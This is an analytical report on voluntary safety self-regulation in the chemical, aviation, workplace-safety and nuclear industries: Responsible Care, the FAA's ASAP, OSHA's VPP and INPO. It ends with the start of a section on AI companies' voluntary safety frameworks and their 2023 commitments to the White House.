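The Canadian association opened its programme to outsiders much earlier than the US association did. It sent drafts of its codes to an unpaid panel of 12 outside experts and environmental and labour advocates, and each code went through six or seven versions on average. External verification began in 1994, more than a decade before the US association required it. The Canadian association also asked one member to leave for not consulting the public as the programme required.

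Under the Chemistry Industry Association of Canada's *Responsible Care Commitments* (2025), a new member still has three years to put the codes into practice and then undergo public verification. The association publishes the verification team's report, which names any areas that need correction. In August 2026 it posted reports on companies including Evonik and Trimac. A neighbour can therefore read the verifiers' assessment of a particular company, which a certificate alone would not provide.

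It is unclear whether this openness produces better results. Canadian members cut their total emissions, excluding carbon dioxide, by 63% between 1992 and 1999 while output grew. Moffet and colleagues credit the programme with getting every member to make cuts, not just the leaders, but say that government reporting rules, legal limits and other voluntary schemes also contributed. Their figures do not compare members with non-members, so they are weaker evidence than the US studies.

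The US and Canadian programmes are now converging on the American model. American Chemistry Council's *U.S. and Canada Chemistry Leaders Strengthen Responsible Care® through MOU* (2026) announced an agreement in February that will make the two US certification standards the only way for Canadian members to meet their certification requirement. The associations expect this to spare multinational companies duplicate audits.

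### Why it never became law

The offshore regulator turned an industry standard into law by adopting its text. No US agency did the same with Responsible Care, probably because in 1990, two years after the programme began, Congress ordered separate rules on the most dangerous part of what it covered. By 2002, according to Phillips's figures, legal requirements had gradually come to cover three-quarters of the programme, but the programme as a whole was never made compulsory.

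Much of what remained would be hard to enforce. Responsible Care asks companies to listen to their neighbours and to watch over their products after sale, subjects that no single regulator covers. The Canadian association calls its own codes "deliberately open to interpretation". That may encourage a willing company to think harder, but it would also make violations hard for an inspector to prove. Gunningham recommended combining the industry's programme with government regulation and third-party oversight.

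The industry also had reason to keep the programme voluntary. Moffet and colleagues report that Canadian producers hoped it would forestall restrictive regulation, and the American Chemistry Council (ACC) still cites the programme in debates over new rules. In February 2026, the ACC praised the EPA's plan to loosen the Risk Management Program and pointed to Responsible Care as evidence of its members' commitment to preventing accidents (*ACC Welcomes Chemical Safety Proposal*, 2026). The plan would remove or narrow the requirement for outside audits, although the ACC has required its members to pass them since 2005.

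## Programmes that offer relief from penalties or inspections

Members of Responsible Care may have had fewer planned OSHA inspections than other chemical firms, but OSHA never promised them fewer. Two other US programmes openly offer relief from enforcement to attract members. Under the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), the FAA does not punish airline staff who report their own honest mistakes. Under the Voluntary Protection Programs (VPP), OSHA exempts approved worksites from routine inspections. Both programmes have run for decades, and neither has become compulsory.

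The FAA waives penalties and gains information it would otherwise lack, while OSHA gives up inspections, one of its main ways of checking whether a worksite still deserves the exemption.

### Reporting a mistake without punishment

The FAA's guidance circular *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020) sets out the current procedure. A company, the FAA and usually a union sign a memorandum of understanding for one group of employees, such as pilots, mechanics or flight attendants. Airlines, repair stations and other aviation firms can take part.

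Suppose a pilot strays from an assigned altitude and reports it. The airline's ASAP manager logs the report and passes it to an event review committee of an airline manager, a pilots' representative and an FAA inspector. The committee can interview the people involved. It decides by consensus whether the programme covers the report and what should happen next, so each member must find the decision acceptable, if not ideal. If they cannot agree about an apparent violation, the FAA inspector decides.

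Since 2018 the law has presumed that a report qualifies unless the committee finds a reason to exclude it. Once the committee accepts the pilot's report, the FAA takes no action over the violation. The committee may ask for retraining or counselling, which should not appear in the pilot's personnel file. A pilot who does not complete the retraining or counselling loses the protection.

How much protection a reporter gets depends on the conduct reported.

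| Type of report | What the FAA may do | What the airline may do |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the committee | Nothing against the reporter | Discipline the reporter only on information it obtained without the report |
| Excluded for reckless or deliberate conduct, repeated violations or acts outside work | Open its own investigation from basic facts such as the flight number and apparent violation | Same as above |
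| Excluded for crime, drugs, alcohol or falsification | Use the whole report as evidence and refer it to the police | Use the report to support discipline |

The committee can also reject a late report, unless it is the FAA's only source of information about the event. This exception allows late reports of mistakes that nobody else noticed.

The programme protects staff who report, but it also puts some pressure on those who stay silent, because a colleague's report can expose them. If a captain reports a violation and the first officer does not, the committee can invite the first officer to file a report. If the first officer ignores the invitation, the committee refers the possible violation to the FAA for investigation.

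The committee has less power over the airline. It can recommend company-wide changes to procedures or training, but the airline may decline them as long as the ASAP manager records why.

The FAA has offered more generous relief from penalties over time. It proposed a two-year trial in *Proposed Advisory Circular (AC) 120-XX, Air Transportation Partnership for Safety Programs* (1996). The first guidance, FAA (1997), promised only "lesser enforcement action" for reported violations. According to the FAA's *Best Practices for Event Review Committees*, the programme still covered only one airline's pilots when Sandia Laboratories studied it in 2000. In October 2015 the FAA stopped taking even administrative action over accepted reports.

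### Disputes that suspended the programme

Any party can leave an ASAP at any time and for any reason. In the late 2000s several airlines and unions left, almost always because of a dispute over discipline.

American Airlines had taken part for 14 years, and other airlines had used its programme as a model. According to NBC DFW, the Allied Pilots Association accused the company of using reports to discipline captains for inadvertent errors. The union asked for stronger protection in the agreement, and the programme lapsed when the two sides could not agree. AVweb's *Voluntary Error Reporting Dropped* reported that pilots at Delta and its subsidiary Comair had also left, and Defense Daily's *Air Safety Program on the Skids* reported the same of US Airways. Delta and its pilots later agreed to restart their programme, and the FAA urged American and US Airways to do the same.

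Comair's mechanics joined an FAA safety programme in 2008 and left in August 2010. Their union, which represented 530 of them, said the airline had disciplined members who submitted reports (FlightGlobal). A union official told AIN that the union had been raising the problem with both Comair and the FAA for months (*Comair Mechanics Pull Out of FAA Safety Program*, 2010).

In April 2011 Air Wisconsin's pilots withdrew from the programme. A crew had accidentally flown into restricted airspace over Washington after taking off from Reagan National Airport, and the union said that the airline forced the first officer to resign. AIN's *Air Wisconsin Pilots Opt Out of Asap* (2011) reports that union leaders were still waiting for the airline to explain why. Air traffic controllers usually notice a deviation like this, so an airline can learn of it without a pilot's report. Under the current guidance,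 the airline could discipline the pilot on that independent evidence, and the pilot could not tell whether the report had played a part.

These accounts come mostly from unions, and the disciplinary cases may seem few compared with years of reports, but they could still discourage reporting. Suppose that a pilot's error has a 1% chance of coming to light in some other way, and that the punishment would be the same however the airline found out. If the airline disciplines 2% of the pilots who report, the pilot is safer staying silent. Reporting is still worthwhile when controllers have already seen the error. A loss of trust would therefore first reduce reports of errors that the FAA is unlikely to learn about any other way.

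### Companies that disclose their own violations

The FAA similarly forgoes enforcement under its Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program if a company detects a violation, reports it to the agency and promptly fixes the cause. In October 2019 an executive order directed federal agencies to encourage this kind of self-reporting by offering reduced or waived penalties.

Companies can abuse this arrangement more easily than employees can abuse theirs. An altitude error is usually over by the time a pilot reports it, but a company may disclose a violation that is still going on, such as an overdue inspection. The relief makes sense only if the violation stops. If the FAA's inspector accepts the company's claim that it has stopped without checking, the disclosure can protect the company while it continues to break the rule.

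A company also has reason to blame its staff. The FAA can accept an event review committee's corrective action, such as retraining a mechanic, as all or part of the company's fix, but only if the employee was entirely responsible for the violation and it did not reflect a faulty procedure. Retraining one mechanic costs much less than rewriting a maintenance system, so the company saves money if the FAA accepts too readily that the employee alone was at fault. The FAA can also accept a company's disclosure when the agency already knows of the violation from an employee's report, which leaves the company with little reason to disclose first.

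### How a worksite joins OSHA's programme

OSHA set up the VPP in 1982 to recognise worksites with exemplary safety management systems. The main account of how it has worked is *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal agencies for Congress.

To qualify, a worksite must have had its safety management system in place for at least a year. It must have no open enforcement action and no wilful violation in the previous three years, and its injury and illness rates must be below the average for its industry. In 2008 OSHA relaxed the requirement on rates by letting sites compare theirs with the industry average for any one of the three most recent years.

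Three to five OSHA staff then spend about four days at the site, interviewing employees, checking injury records and walking through the facility. The team can include trained volunteers from other VPP sites. OSHA gives the best sites "Star" status and returns every three to five years. Sites that need some improvement can enter at a lower level, called Merit, for a limited time. Every participant must also send OSHA a self-evaluation each year.

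In return, OSHA takes the site off its list for planned inspections. It still inspects after a death or serious injury, or when a worker complains.

The exemption matters most at plants that could explode, because a planned inspection is a chance to find the hazard before an accident. In 2024 the VPP included 277 sites covered by OSHA's process safety standard. OSHA's *Voluntary Protection Programs Policies and Procedures Manual* (2026) requires these sites to answer extra questions every year, and evaluators ask further questions from OSHA's refinery inspection campaign when they visit. OSHA carried out very few planned process safety inspections before the Texas City explosion, so a visit every few years may have given some of these plants more scrutiny than they would have had outside the programme.

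### Growth by target

The VPP grew from 11 worksites in 1982 to 180 in 1994, according to ISHN, a safety trade magazine. OSHA's count, which includes worksites in state-run programmes, rose to 678 in 2000 and 2,161 in 2008, and peaked at 2,436 in 2010.

Much of the growth came from OSHA's own efforts. The agency set its regional offices yearly targets for new sites, totalling 1,381 between 2003 and 2008, and the regions approved 1,108. Several regional administrators told GAO that they would struggle to expand further with the staff they had. OSHA also admitted seven of its own area offices as models for other federal agencies.

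The Obama administration moved money and inspectors from the VPP to enforcement, and the number of federally approved sites fell from 1,720 in 2010 to 1,534 in July 2014. *VPP level of engagement in mid-2014* (Johnson, 2014) reports that OSHA's head at the time blamed tight budgets. At the start of 2026, BIC Magazine's *The future of OSHA's cooperative programs* put the combined federal and state total at nearly 1,900.

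In 2008, near its peak, the programme covered only about one in 4,000 US worksites and just under 1% of private-sector workers. OSHA officials and participants told GAO they promoted it to other employers by citing benefits such as higher productivity and lower insurance premiums. But OSHA must have the staff to visit each site, and a site must already be safer than average to join, so the programme could not have expanded to an industry's least safe firms without changing its purpose.

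### Sites that kept their status after deaths

GAO looked at what OSHA did after 32 workers died at 30 VPP sites between January 2003 and August 2008. OSHA's policy was to review a site's safety system after a death and decide whether the site should stay in the programme. GAO found no record of such a review in any of the 30 programme files, so it questioned the regional offices and read their inspection reports.

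| What happened to the site | Number of sites |
|---|---|
| Stayed in the programme until its next scheduled review | 17 |
| Received one-year conditional status | 5 |
| Withdrew voluntarily | 5 |
| OSHA had not finished investigating | 3 |

One of the 17 sites had three fatal accidents in five years. Another kept its Star status after OSHA cited it for ten violations related to a death, seven of them serious. The Center for Public Integrity (2012), a non-profit news organisation, later counted more than 80 deaths at VPP sites since 2000 and found that OSHA rarely removed a site even after finding serious violations.

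Deaths still seem to have been rarer at these sites than elsewhere. The programme covered roughly half a million workers in 2003 and 885,000 in 2008. At the national rate, that many workers would have had at least 20 deaths a year, but GAO counted 32 in more than five years. The comparison is rough, because GAO may have missed some deaths and the national total includes dangerous occupations with few VPP sites. The audit is better evidence that OSHA did not check whether sites still deserved their status than that the sites were unusually dangerous.

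The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Voluntary Protection Program* (2013) reports that the problem had continued. It found that 236 of 1,834 participants (13%) had high injury rates or violations, and that most of them stayed in the programme. Of the 236 participants, 157 had injury and illness rates above their industry's average. OSHA had cited the other 79 for serious, wilful or repeated violations after inspections that followed deaths, severe injuries, complaints or referrals. OSHA was late in re-evaluating a further 11% of participants. It kept its records in at least 11 databases that did not match, so it could not say exactly how many sites were in the programme.

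OSHA's policy allowed a site with above-average injury rates to stay in the programme for up to six years. The agency took three or four years to establish that the rates were high, then gave the site two more to bring them down. OSHA replied to the auditors that injury rates were only one of many factors and that a site above the average was not necessarily failing its workers.

That defence is reasonable for small sites. In an industry that averages 2.4 cases a year per 100 workers, a site with 50 workers exceeds the average with its second case of the year, so it takes a few years of data to separate bad luck from bad management. But the defence does not explain why GAO found one site in the Star programme even though its rate had been above the industry average in each of the previous four years.

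A second audit, the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs Require Better Information* (2017), was more favourable. Between July 2013 and September 2016, 23 of 1,410 participants reported a death or an accident that put at least three people in hospital, and OSHA followed up all of them properly. However, all 15 people who died at Texas City worked for contractors, and OSHA could not be sure that it knew of every contractor's death at VPP sites, because contractors do not always mention that they were working at one. One participant had 1,478 contract workers but did not identify any of their employers, and OSHA obtained a list of 97 companies only when the auditors asked.

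### What the injury rates can show

OSHA's annual summary, *Voluntary Protection Programs*, reports that participating fixed worksites outside construction had 53% fewer recordable injuries and illnesses than their industries' averages in 2024, and 59% fewer cases serious enough to keep someone from their normal work. The agency's figures for 2023 were 59% and 63%. OSHA estimates that these sites avoided 3,605 injuries and illnesses in 2024 compared with their industries.

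That estimate counts the whole difference as an effect of the programme, but a site can join only if its rates are already below average. VPP sites would therefore have lower rates than their industries even if joining had changed nothing. GAO noted in 2009 that OSHA had not compared participants with similar sites outside the programme. OSHA had commissioned a study from the polling company Gallup, but only 46% of sites replied, and GAO judged the results unreliable.

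The rates are also doubtful. Where GAO could compare the rates sites reported with those OSHA staff found on visits, 35% did not match. One site reported no injuries when its true rate was 1.7 per 100 workers. In the inspector general's 2013 sample of 63 evaluations, 60% of the rates differed from the sites' annual reports by more than half. The sample was not random, so the 60% figure may not hold across the programme.

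Some employees told GAO that managers used the VPP's injury-rate requirement to pressure workers not to report injuries. A site that records every minor injury can lose its VPP status and its exemption from routine inspections, which it could keep by hiding some injuries.

### Changes and proposed laws in 2025 and 2026

OSHA created the VPP by administrative decision, so a future administration could shrink or end it the same way. Supporters want Congress to make it permanent by passing the *Michael Enzi Voluntary Protection Program Act of 2025*. A Republican and a Democrat introduced the bill in the House in April 2025, and a senator introduced a companion bill the same day. The Act would require OSHA to run the programme, but employers could still choose whether to join.

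A House committee approved the bill in September 2025 by 19 votes to 16, with only Republicans in favour. Bloomberg Government's *Safety Assistance Program, Retirement Oversight Advance in House* (2025) reported that OSHA would have to spend at least 5% of its funds on the programme, while Safety+Health's *House committee approves bill that would bolster OSHA's VPP budget* described 5% as the maximum. The committee sent its amended version to the full House in March 2026. The bill will lapse if it does not pass both chambers before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

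Opponents mostly object that these programmes weaken enforcement. At a House hearing in 2025, Representative Ilhan Omar said that such programmes have their place but are "no substitute for clear standards that are actively enforced" (quoted in Safety+Health's *Amid push to deregulate OSHA and cut budgets, lawmakers debate compliance assistance*). The AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, argued in testimony that the law requires OSHA to enforce its standards and that its resources have already shrunk severely. Unless Congress gives OSHA more money, any money reserved for the VPP must come from other work, including inspections at employers that would never qualify.

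Since 16 June 2026 OSHA has required the programme's participants to run a safety management system with seven elements instead of four, in line with the voluntary guidelines it published for all employers in 2016. One of the seven is coordination with contractors and staffing agencies, the area where the 2017 audit found OSHA's information weakest. OSHA also created an "Elite" distinction for sites with at least 15 consecutive years of Star status and an "Emeritus" distinction for former participants with at least 25. The participants' association supported the move to seven elements, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *VPPPA Endorses OSHA Changes to Voluntary Protection Programs* (2026).

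### Whether compulsion would reduce candour

The FAA has long defended voluntary reporting by arguing that people would otherwise keep quiet. In 1996 it said that the new programmes would produce information that "may not otherwise be obtainable", and its 2020 guidance repeats the point. It similarly said that an older reporting scheme, begun in 1975, depended on a "free, unrestricted flow of information" (FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D*). The FAA was defending its own programmes and did not test these claims in the documents.

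The argument is most convincing for mistakes that only one person knows about. A law could require pilots to report every such mistake, but nobody could tell when a pilot had broken it. The argument is much weaker for events that leave evidence. OSHA requires all employers to report work-related deaths and severe injuries, and an employer who hides a death runs a real risk of being caught.

The union withdrawals give the argument some support, because they show that staff take threats to their protection seriously, but they do not show how many hazards went unreported afterwards. One test would be to compare reports at American before and after it left with those at airlines that stayed. The confidentiality that encourages reports would make this hard for outsiders, because the FAA keeps its quarterly summaries of each programme's results on an internal system and federal rules protect them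 from release.

Voluntary participation does not guarantee honest reporting. Auditors found the injury figures from worksites in OSHA's VPP unreliable. OSHA rewards low injury counts, whereas the FAA rewards reporting. A mandatory programme that protected people who reported problems could well produce more honest information than a voluntary one that penalised sites for their injury counts.

A government can also require a company to have a reporting system without requiring employees to use it. US airlines must now have a confidential reporting channel as part of their mandatory SMS, and the FAA accepts an ASAP as one way to provide it. If an airline's pilots left their ASAP, the airline would still have to give them another confidential way to report. The candour argument is therefore a good reason to protect people who report, but a poor reason to exempt a company from having a reporting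 system.

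## Nuclear power and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

US nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979 as a private body that evaluates and rates their plants and keeps the ratings confidential. Every US utility that runs a nuclear power plant belongs to INPO, although no law requires it. By comparison, most US chemical firms stayed out of Responsible Care.

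INPO works alongside a strong regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects the same plants and can order a utility to shut one down. This makes it hard to tell how much INPO could achieve alone.

### Three Mile Island and the reasons for joining

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, letting cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency water supply, and part of the reactor core melted. It was the worst accident in US commercial nuclear power, but its health effects were very minor.

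Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. Operators there had also cut back the emergency water, but they recovered in time. Nobody had made sure that the operators in Pennsylvania learned from the incident.

The Kemeny Commission, the presidential commission on the accident, concluded that following government rules was not enough and that the industry had to set and enforce its own standards. *Le rôle de l'INPO aux Etats-Unis*, by INPO's president, Pate, quotes this conclusion as the background to INPO's creation. The utilities had already begun to act. An NRC report from October 1979, the month the Kemeny Commission reported, mentions INPO's plan to accredit training programmes.

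The utilities had unusually strong reasons to take part. The public was likely to blame the whole industry for one company's accident, and the political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. If the damage from an accident exceeds the owner's liability insurance, federal law also requires the owners of all the other reactors to contribute, now more than $150 million per reactor. Most utilities were also local monopolies at the time, so a careful one had little reason to fear that a careless rival would undercut it.

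Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the utilities it covers, made INPO membership a condition of cover. NRC rules require owners to carry about $1 billion of insurance for stabilising and cleaning up a damaged reactor, so a utility outside INPO would have trouble meeting the conditions of its licence.

### Evaluations, ratings and premiums

About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant, including specialists from other utilities. The team watches people work and compares what it sees with industry best practice. If it finds a serious gap, it writes an "area for improvement" that describes the gap and its causes, and INPO follows up with the plant. INPO has 300 staff and about 60 people on loan from utilities, according to an interview with one of its executives, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026).

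Between visits, INPO monitors data that every plant reports in the same form. It sorts plants into four categories by how much attention they need. Just under 70% are in the category for plants that need the least, and INPO wants 90% there by 2030. It also examines companies' head offices, which the NRC does not usually do. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, called INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" in an interview for *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026).

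INPO gives each plant an overall rating, with 1 as the best. Rees describes how its president showed every utility's ratings, by name, at an annual meeting of chief executives. A chief executive with a poor rating had to sit among colleagues who knew his plant put theirs at risk. The utilities' chief executives also sit on INPO's board and pay for the evaluations that can embarrass them.

The ratings also affect what a plant pays NEIL for insurance. Trout (2025) explains in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance normally weakens the incentive to take care, because the insurer bears part of the loss. Insurers can counter this by monitoring their customers, charging riskier ones more or refusing to cover them. NEIL can rely on INPO for much of the monitoring, and its policyholders have reason to want the monitoring done well because they own the insurer and share its losses.

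Premiums are probably a weaker incentive than lost output. INPO executive Jeff Place told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. An idle 1,000-megawatt reactor also loses nearly $1 million in sales a day at $40 a megawatt-hour.

### Peer pressure at Peach Bottom

The NRC ordered Philadelphia Electric to shut both reactors at its Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania on 31 March 1987, after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years with little result.

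In Rees's account, the shutdown gave INPO an opportunity to intervene. The company's first recovery plan focused on the operators, but in January 1988 Pate wrote to the company's chairman that corporate management was at fault and that the plant was an embarrassment to the industry. Within months the president had resigned and the chairman had announced his early retirement. The reactors restarted in 1989 under new managers.

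The NRC could close the plant, but it would have found it much harder to tell a utility's board that its top executives were the problem. INPO could do that because it spoke for the other utilities. But INPO's private criticism had failed for years, and the company changed its leadership only when two of its reactors were idle and it needed the NRC's permission to restart them. Rees therefore attributes much of INPO's authority to the NRC.

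### The hole in the reactor lid at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers repairing the reactor at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found that boric acid from leaking coolant had eaten a hole the size of a football through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a centimetre thick held back the coolant. If it had burst, the plant would have depended on its emergency systems to keep the core from melting.

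The corrosion at Davis-Besse had gone on for several years. INPO's teams visited during that time and NRC inspectors worked at the plant every day, but neither recognised the danger. The owner, FirstEnergy, had repeatedly put off properly cleaning and inspecting the reactor's lid. In late 2001 NRC staff, worried about cracks at similar reactors, drafted an order to shut the plant for an inspection by the end of the year, but the agency let it run until February. The NRC's inspector general later found that the cost to FirstEnergy had influenced this decision.

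Peer review is poorly suited to catching a mistake that the reviewers share. Many engineers in the industry believed that boric acid on a hot reactor lid would dry into harmless crystals, so a visitor from another utility could have seen the deposits without alarm. INPO later sent its members a report on the failure, and in 2004 it published principles for a strong safety culture. In *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell lists the failure among events showing that individual companies can run into trouble "even with a mature industry".

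### Crediting the improvement

US nuclear plants have improved a great deal since 1980. They then produced less than 60% of the electricity they could have generated at full power, and by the early 2000s they produced about 90%. Safety measures have improved too. In February 2026 King (2026), in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, a paper by the NRC's top staff official, compared the years since 2000, when the agency introduced its current inspection system:

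| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Events that could have led towards an accident | Down about 60% over 25 years |
| Emergency reactor shutdowns | About half as many a year since 2020 as in 2000–2004 |
| Inspection findings above the lowest level of significance | About 70% fewer a year since 2015 than in 2000–2014 |

Reactor closures explain little of this, because King's results are much the same per operating reactor. King credits plant modifications, better maintenance and extra safety equipment, among other things. Weaver, in *Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, partly credits equipment that plants added after the 2011 Fukushima disaster. Neither mentions INPO, although it presses plants for better maintenance.

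A 1998 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described by Camacho, modelled INPO's effects and concluded that its work had led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. But every operator belongs to INPO, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members, as economists did when they studied Responsible Care. Comparing the years before and after 1979 does not isolate INPO's effect either, because the NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island and, from the late 1990s, many plants passed to specialist companies that earned money only when the reactors ran.

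The causes of the improvement at Arkansas Nuclear One are hard to separate. IBEW, the electrical workers' union, reported that INPO had given the plant its top rating two years after reportedly giving it a 3. The union credits a better relationship between managers and workers. The NRC had also placed the plant in its second-lowest performance category in 2015 and inspected it intensively, so INPO, the regulator and the union may all have contributed.

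INPO's plant ratings are confidential, so outside researchers cannot test whether plants improved after a poor rating, or whether they did so before the NRC stepped in.

### How operator training became mandatory

Training is the one part of INPO's work that federal law now backs directly. The change took ten years, and a court forced it.

The Kemeny Commission found serious weaknesses in operators' training. In January 1983 a new law gave the NRC 12 months to issue "regulations, or other appropriate Commission regulatory guidance" establishing requirements for training programmes. INPO was already developing its own accreditation scheme, and that August its accrediting board approved the first five programmes, at the Oconee plant in South Carolina.

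According to the NRC's own history, *Training and Qualification*, NRC staff proposed a rule in February 1984 under which utilities would work out what each job required and train people for it, and the NRC would judge the results. The industry objected, even though its own programmes were moving the same way. INPO's retiring president, Eugene Wilkinson, told the commissioners that a rule would bring most of the accreditation effort "to a halt". Another industry group argued that utilities would settle for meeting the rule instead of aiming higher.

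The industry promised to get ten training programmes ready for accreditation at each existing plant. In January 1985 a senator introduced a bill for a national academy to train nuclear plant staff, which gave the utilities another reason to move quickly. That March the NRC endorsed INPO's accreditation in a policy statement and promised not to issue new training rules for two years if the industry kept its promise. The offshore oil regulator made a similar bargain over its own programme in 1994.

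INPO accredited 131 programmes at 31 sites within months. The NRC reviewed the results, judged the scheme effective and renewed the policy in November 1988.

The campaign group Public Citizen petitioned for binding rules in 1986 and sued, but the court dismissed the case on timing. The group sued again after the 1988 renewal and won on 17 April 1990. Wald (1990), writing for the federal appeals court in *Public Citizen v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, accepted that "regulatory guidance" could mean advice but held that "requirements" could not. The NRC's lawyer had conceded that the agency could not penalise a utility simply for ignoring the policy statement. It would have to prove that the plant was unsafe under other rules. Wald wrote that most utilities might well comply, but that to call this a requirement was "to mock the word".

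The NRC and the industry also argued that binding rules would stifle self-regulation and make plants less safe. Wald replied that they should take this argument to Congress, so the court never decided whether it was true. The full appeals court declined to rehear the case in June 1990, and the Supreme Court turned down the industry's appeal that November.

Four appeals judges had suggested that the NRC could write regulations that kept most of the flexibility it wanted, and the agency did so. In 1991 the commissioners unanimously rejected their staff's first draft as "highly prescriptive" and possibly disruptive, and asked for a rule that covered the same jobs as the industry's accreditation scheme. The final rule came out in April 1993, and plants had until 22 November to comply.

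| | Policy statement, 1985–1993 | Rule, since 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Training based on an analysis of each job | Encouraged | Required |
| INPO accreditation | Encouraged | Optional, but counts as compliance |
| Penalty for a poor training programme | Only if the NRC proved a breach of other rules | Available under the rule itself |
| NRC training inspections | Reviews of the industry's scheme and some audits | Mainly when performance suggests a problem |

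Daily practice changed very little, as the NRC intended. It expected no changes to accredited programmes and decided against routine training inspections. Public comments led to one change in the text, from "technical" to "engineering" in the name of a staff category. Licensed operators stayed under separate, existing rules.

The law did change what could happen to a utility that let its training slip. NRC staff wrote that the rule would end the agency's discretion not to enforce in the areas that the 1985 policy covered. When INPO's accrediting board puts a programme on probation, the NRC checks whether the plant still meets the legal minimum. Probation is not in itself a violation, because the board judges programmes against a standard of excellence. During the rulemaking, INPO gave the NRC a public version of its accreditation criteria, which outsiders could then read for the first time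 in the agency's public document room.

Wilkinson's prediction proved wrong, since accreditation continues and each programme must renew it every six years. A panel of five makes each decision, and three members must come from outside the nuclear utilities. But the NRC had based its rule on the industry's scheme, so the case does not show what a more demanding rule would have done.

### Confidential ratings and the public

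People who live near a nuclear plant cannot see its INPO rating or the report behind it. Critics argue that the companies being assessed therefore hold the best available assessment of a plant's safety. The regulator also handles INPO's work discreetly. Under the procedure described in the NRC's history of the training rule, its inspectors read an accreditation report at the plant. Their public report notes that they have read it but does not give the training programme's accreditation status.

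The industry replies that workers speak more freely to visitors from another utility if their words will not appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit, and that secrecy makes utilities more willing to share their mistakes. In 1984 Critical Mass Energy Project, a group linked to Public Citizen, asked the NRC to release reports on plant events that INPO had given it in confidence. The same appeals court that ruled on training sided with the NRC in 1992, holding that the government may withhold commercial information that a company supplies voluntarily and would not normally publish.

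There is a strong case for keeping interviews and accounts of near misses secret, as there is for pilots' reports to the FAA. The case is weaker for the overall rating, which names no worker. INPO used the threat of publicity in the 1980s, when Pate warned that utilities missing the accreditation deadlines would be publicly identified and suffer "considerable public embarrassment". Publishing ratings might still make evaluators reluctant to give low ones, because a low rating could affect a utility's share price or a dispute with its state regulator.

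The NRC publishes its own assessments, but they distinguish less between plants. For 2025 it placed 90 of 95 reactors in its top category, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. INPO places nearly a third of its plants in categories for those that need more attention. INPO's count includes some foreign plants and the two systems measure different things, but INPO's members see differences between plants that the public does not.

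### Fewer federal inspections

No regulatory change in 2025 or 2026 has given INPO new legal powers, but the NRC is doing less checking itself. A 2024 law and a May 2025 executive order directed the agency to make its oversight more efficient. On 25 March 2026 the commissioners approved changes that, together with others, cut routine inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. Inspection hours at a typical two-reactor site would fall from about 2,000 a year to about 1,250.

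The NRC argues that plants have improved and many inspections now find little. Nilsen (2026), in *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has*, quotes an NRC official, Jeremy Groom, as saying that security, radiation and emergency programmes "don't yield a lot of findings" because the companies run them well. An unnamed NRC employee replied that inspectors had made significant finds that plants had missed. Marzano (2026), in *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014*, argued that the NRC should not judge engineering inspections only by how serious their findings are. These inspections are meant to discover, before an emergency, how close equipment is to failing, and Davis-Besse's lid was a problem of this kind.

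Commissioners Marzano and Crowell both wanted the engineering inspections to stay annual, but the commissioners' joint decision changed the main team inspection to once every three years (Herrera, *Staff Requirements*, 2026). The decision kept a separate inspection of how plants find and fix their own problems, which staff had wanted to drop, but made it smaller and less frequent. By 2028, plants will also lead their own security drills while the NRC observes (Nuclear News, *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs*, 2026).

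Most of the extra responsibility falls on the plants, and INPO is the main outside body left to check how they handle it. Marzano wrote that the changes meant "greater reliance on licensees" and asked for a review of the NRC's agreement with INPO. The commissioners agreed to a review, but only after an assessment due in December 2028. Crowell said that INPO complements the NRC's inspections and cannot replace them. He also recalled that, before Three Mile Island, the NRC had been too focused on licensing new plants to watch existing ones.

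The public will also see less, because the NRC has raised the threshold for recording minor problems in its inspection reports, and some of them will appear only in a plant's own records. In September 2026 the agency proposed a further overhaul of its licensing and oversight rules for both existing plants and new applicants (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*).

INPO may not keep its complete membership either. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot scheme for new reactors was in INPO's programme for suppliers. Most of the nine have never built a reactor, and some expect to own and run their plants themselves. An adviser to one of them, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit to INPO's framework before the NRC had settled how it would oversee very small reactors. INPO has signed confidentiality agreements with seven other developers,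 and Place expects more to engage as their projects advance. Insurers may also push developers to engage, because they consult INPO's practices when deciding whether to cover a reactor. For now, a startup whose reactor is years from producing power loses little by staying out, but an accident at its reactor would harm every utility that belongs to INPO.

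## AI companies' voluntary safety frameworks

AI companies have made safety promises to governments since 2023, and many now publish a frontier safety framework, a policy on how the company will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. The industry has no equivalent of INPO, which sends evaluators to every US nuclear plant, so outsiders have to judge whether AI companies keep their promises mostly from what the companies choose to publish.

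### Promises to governments

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House. They promised to test models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, reward outsiders who found flaws, and protect their model weights. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and a thief who copied them could run the model without the company's monitoring. The other four commitments covered labelling AI-generated audio and images, public reporting, research on risks to society, and using AI for problems such as climate change and disease.

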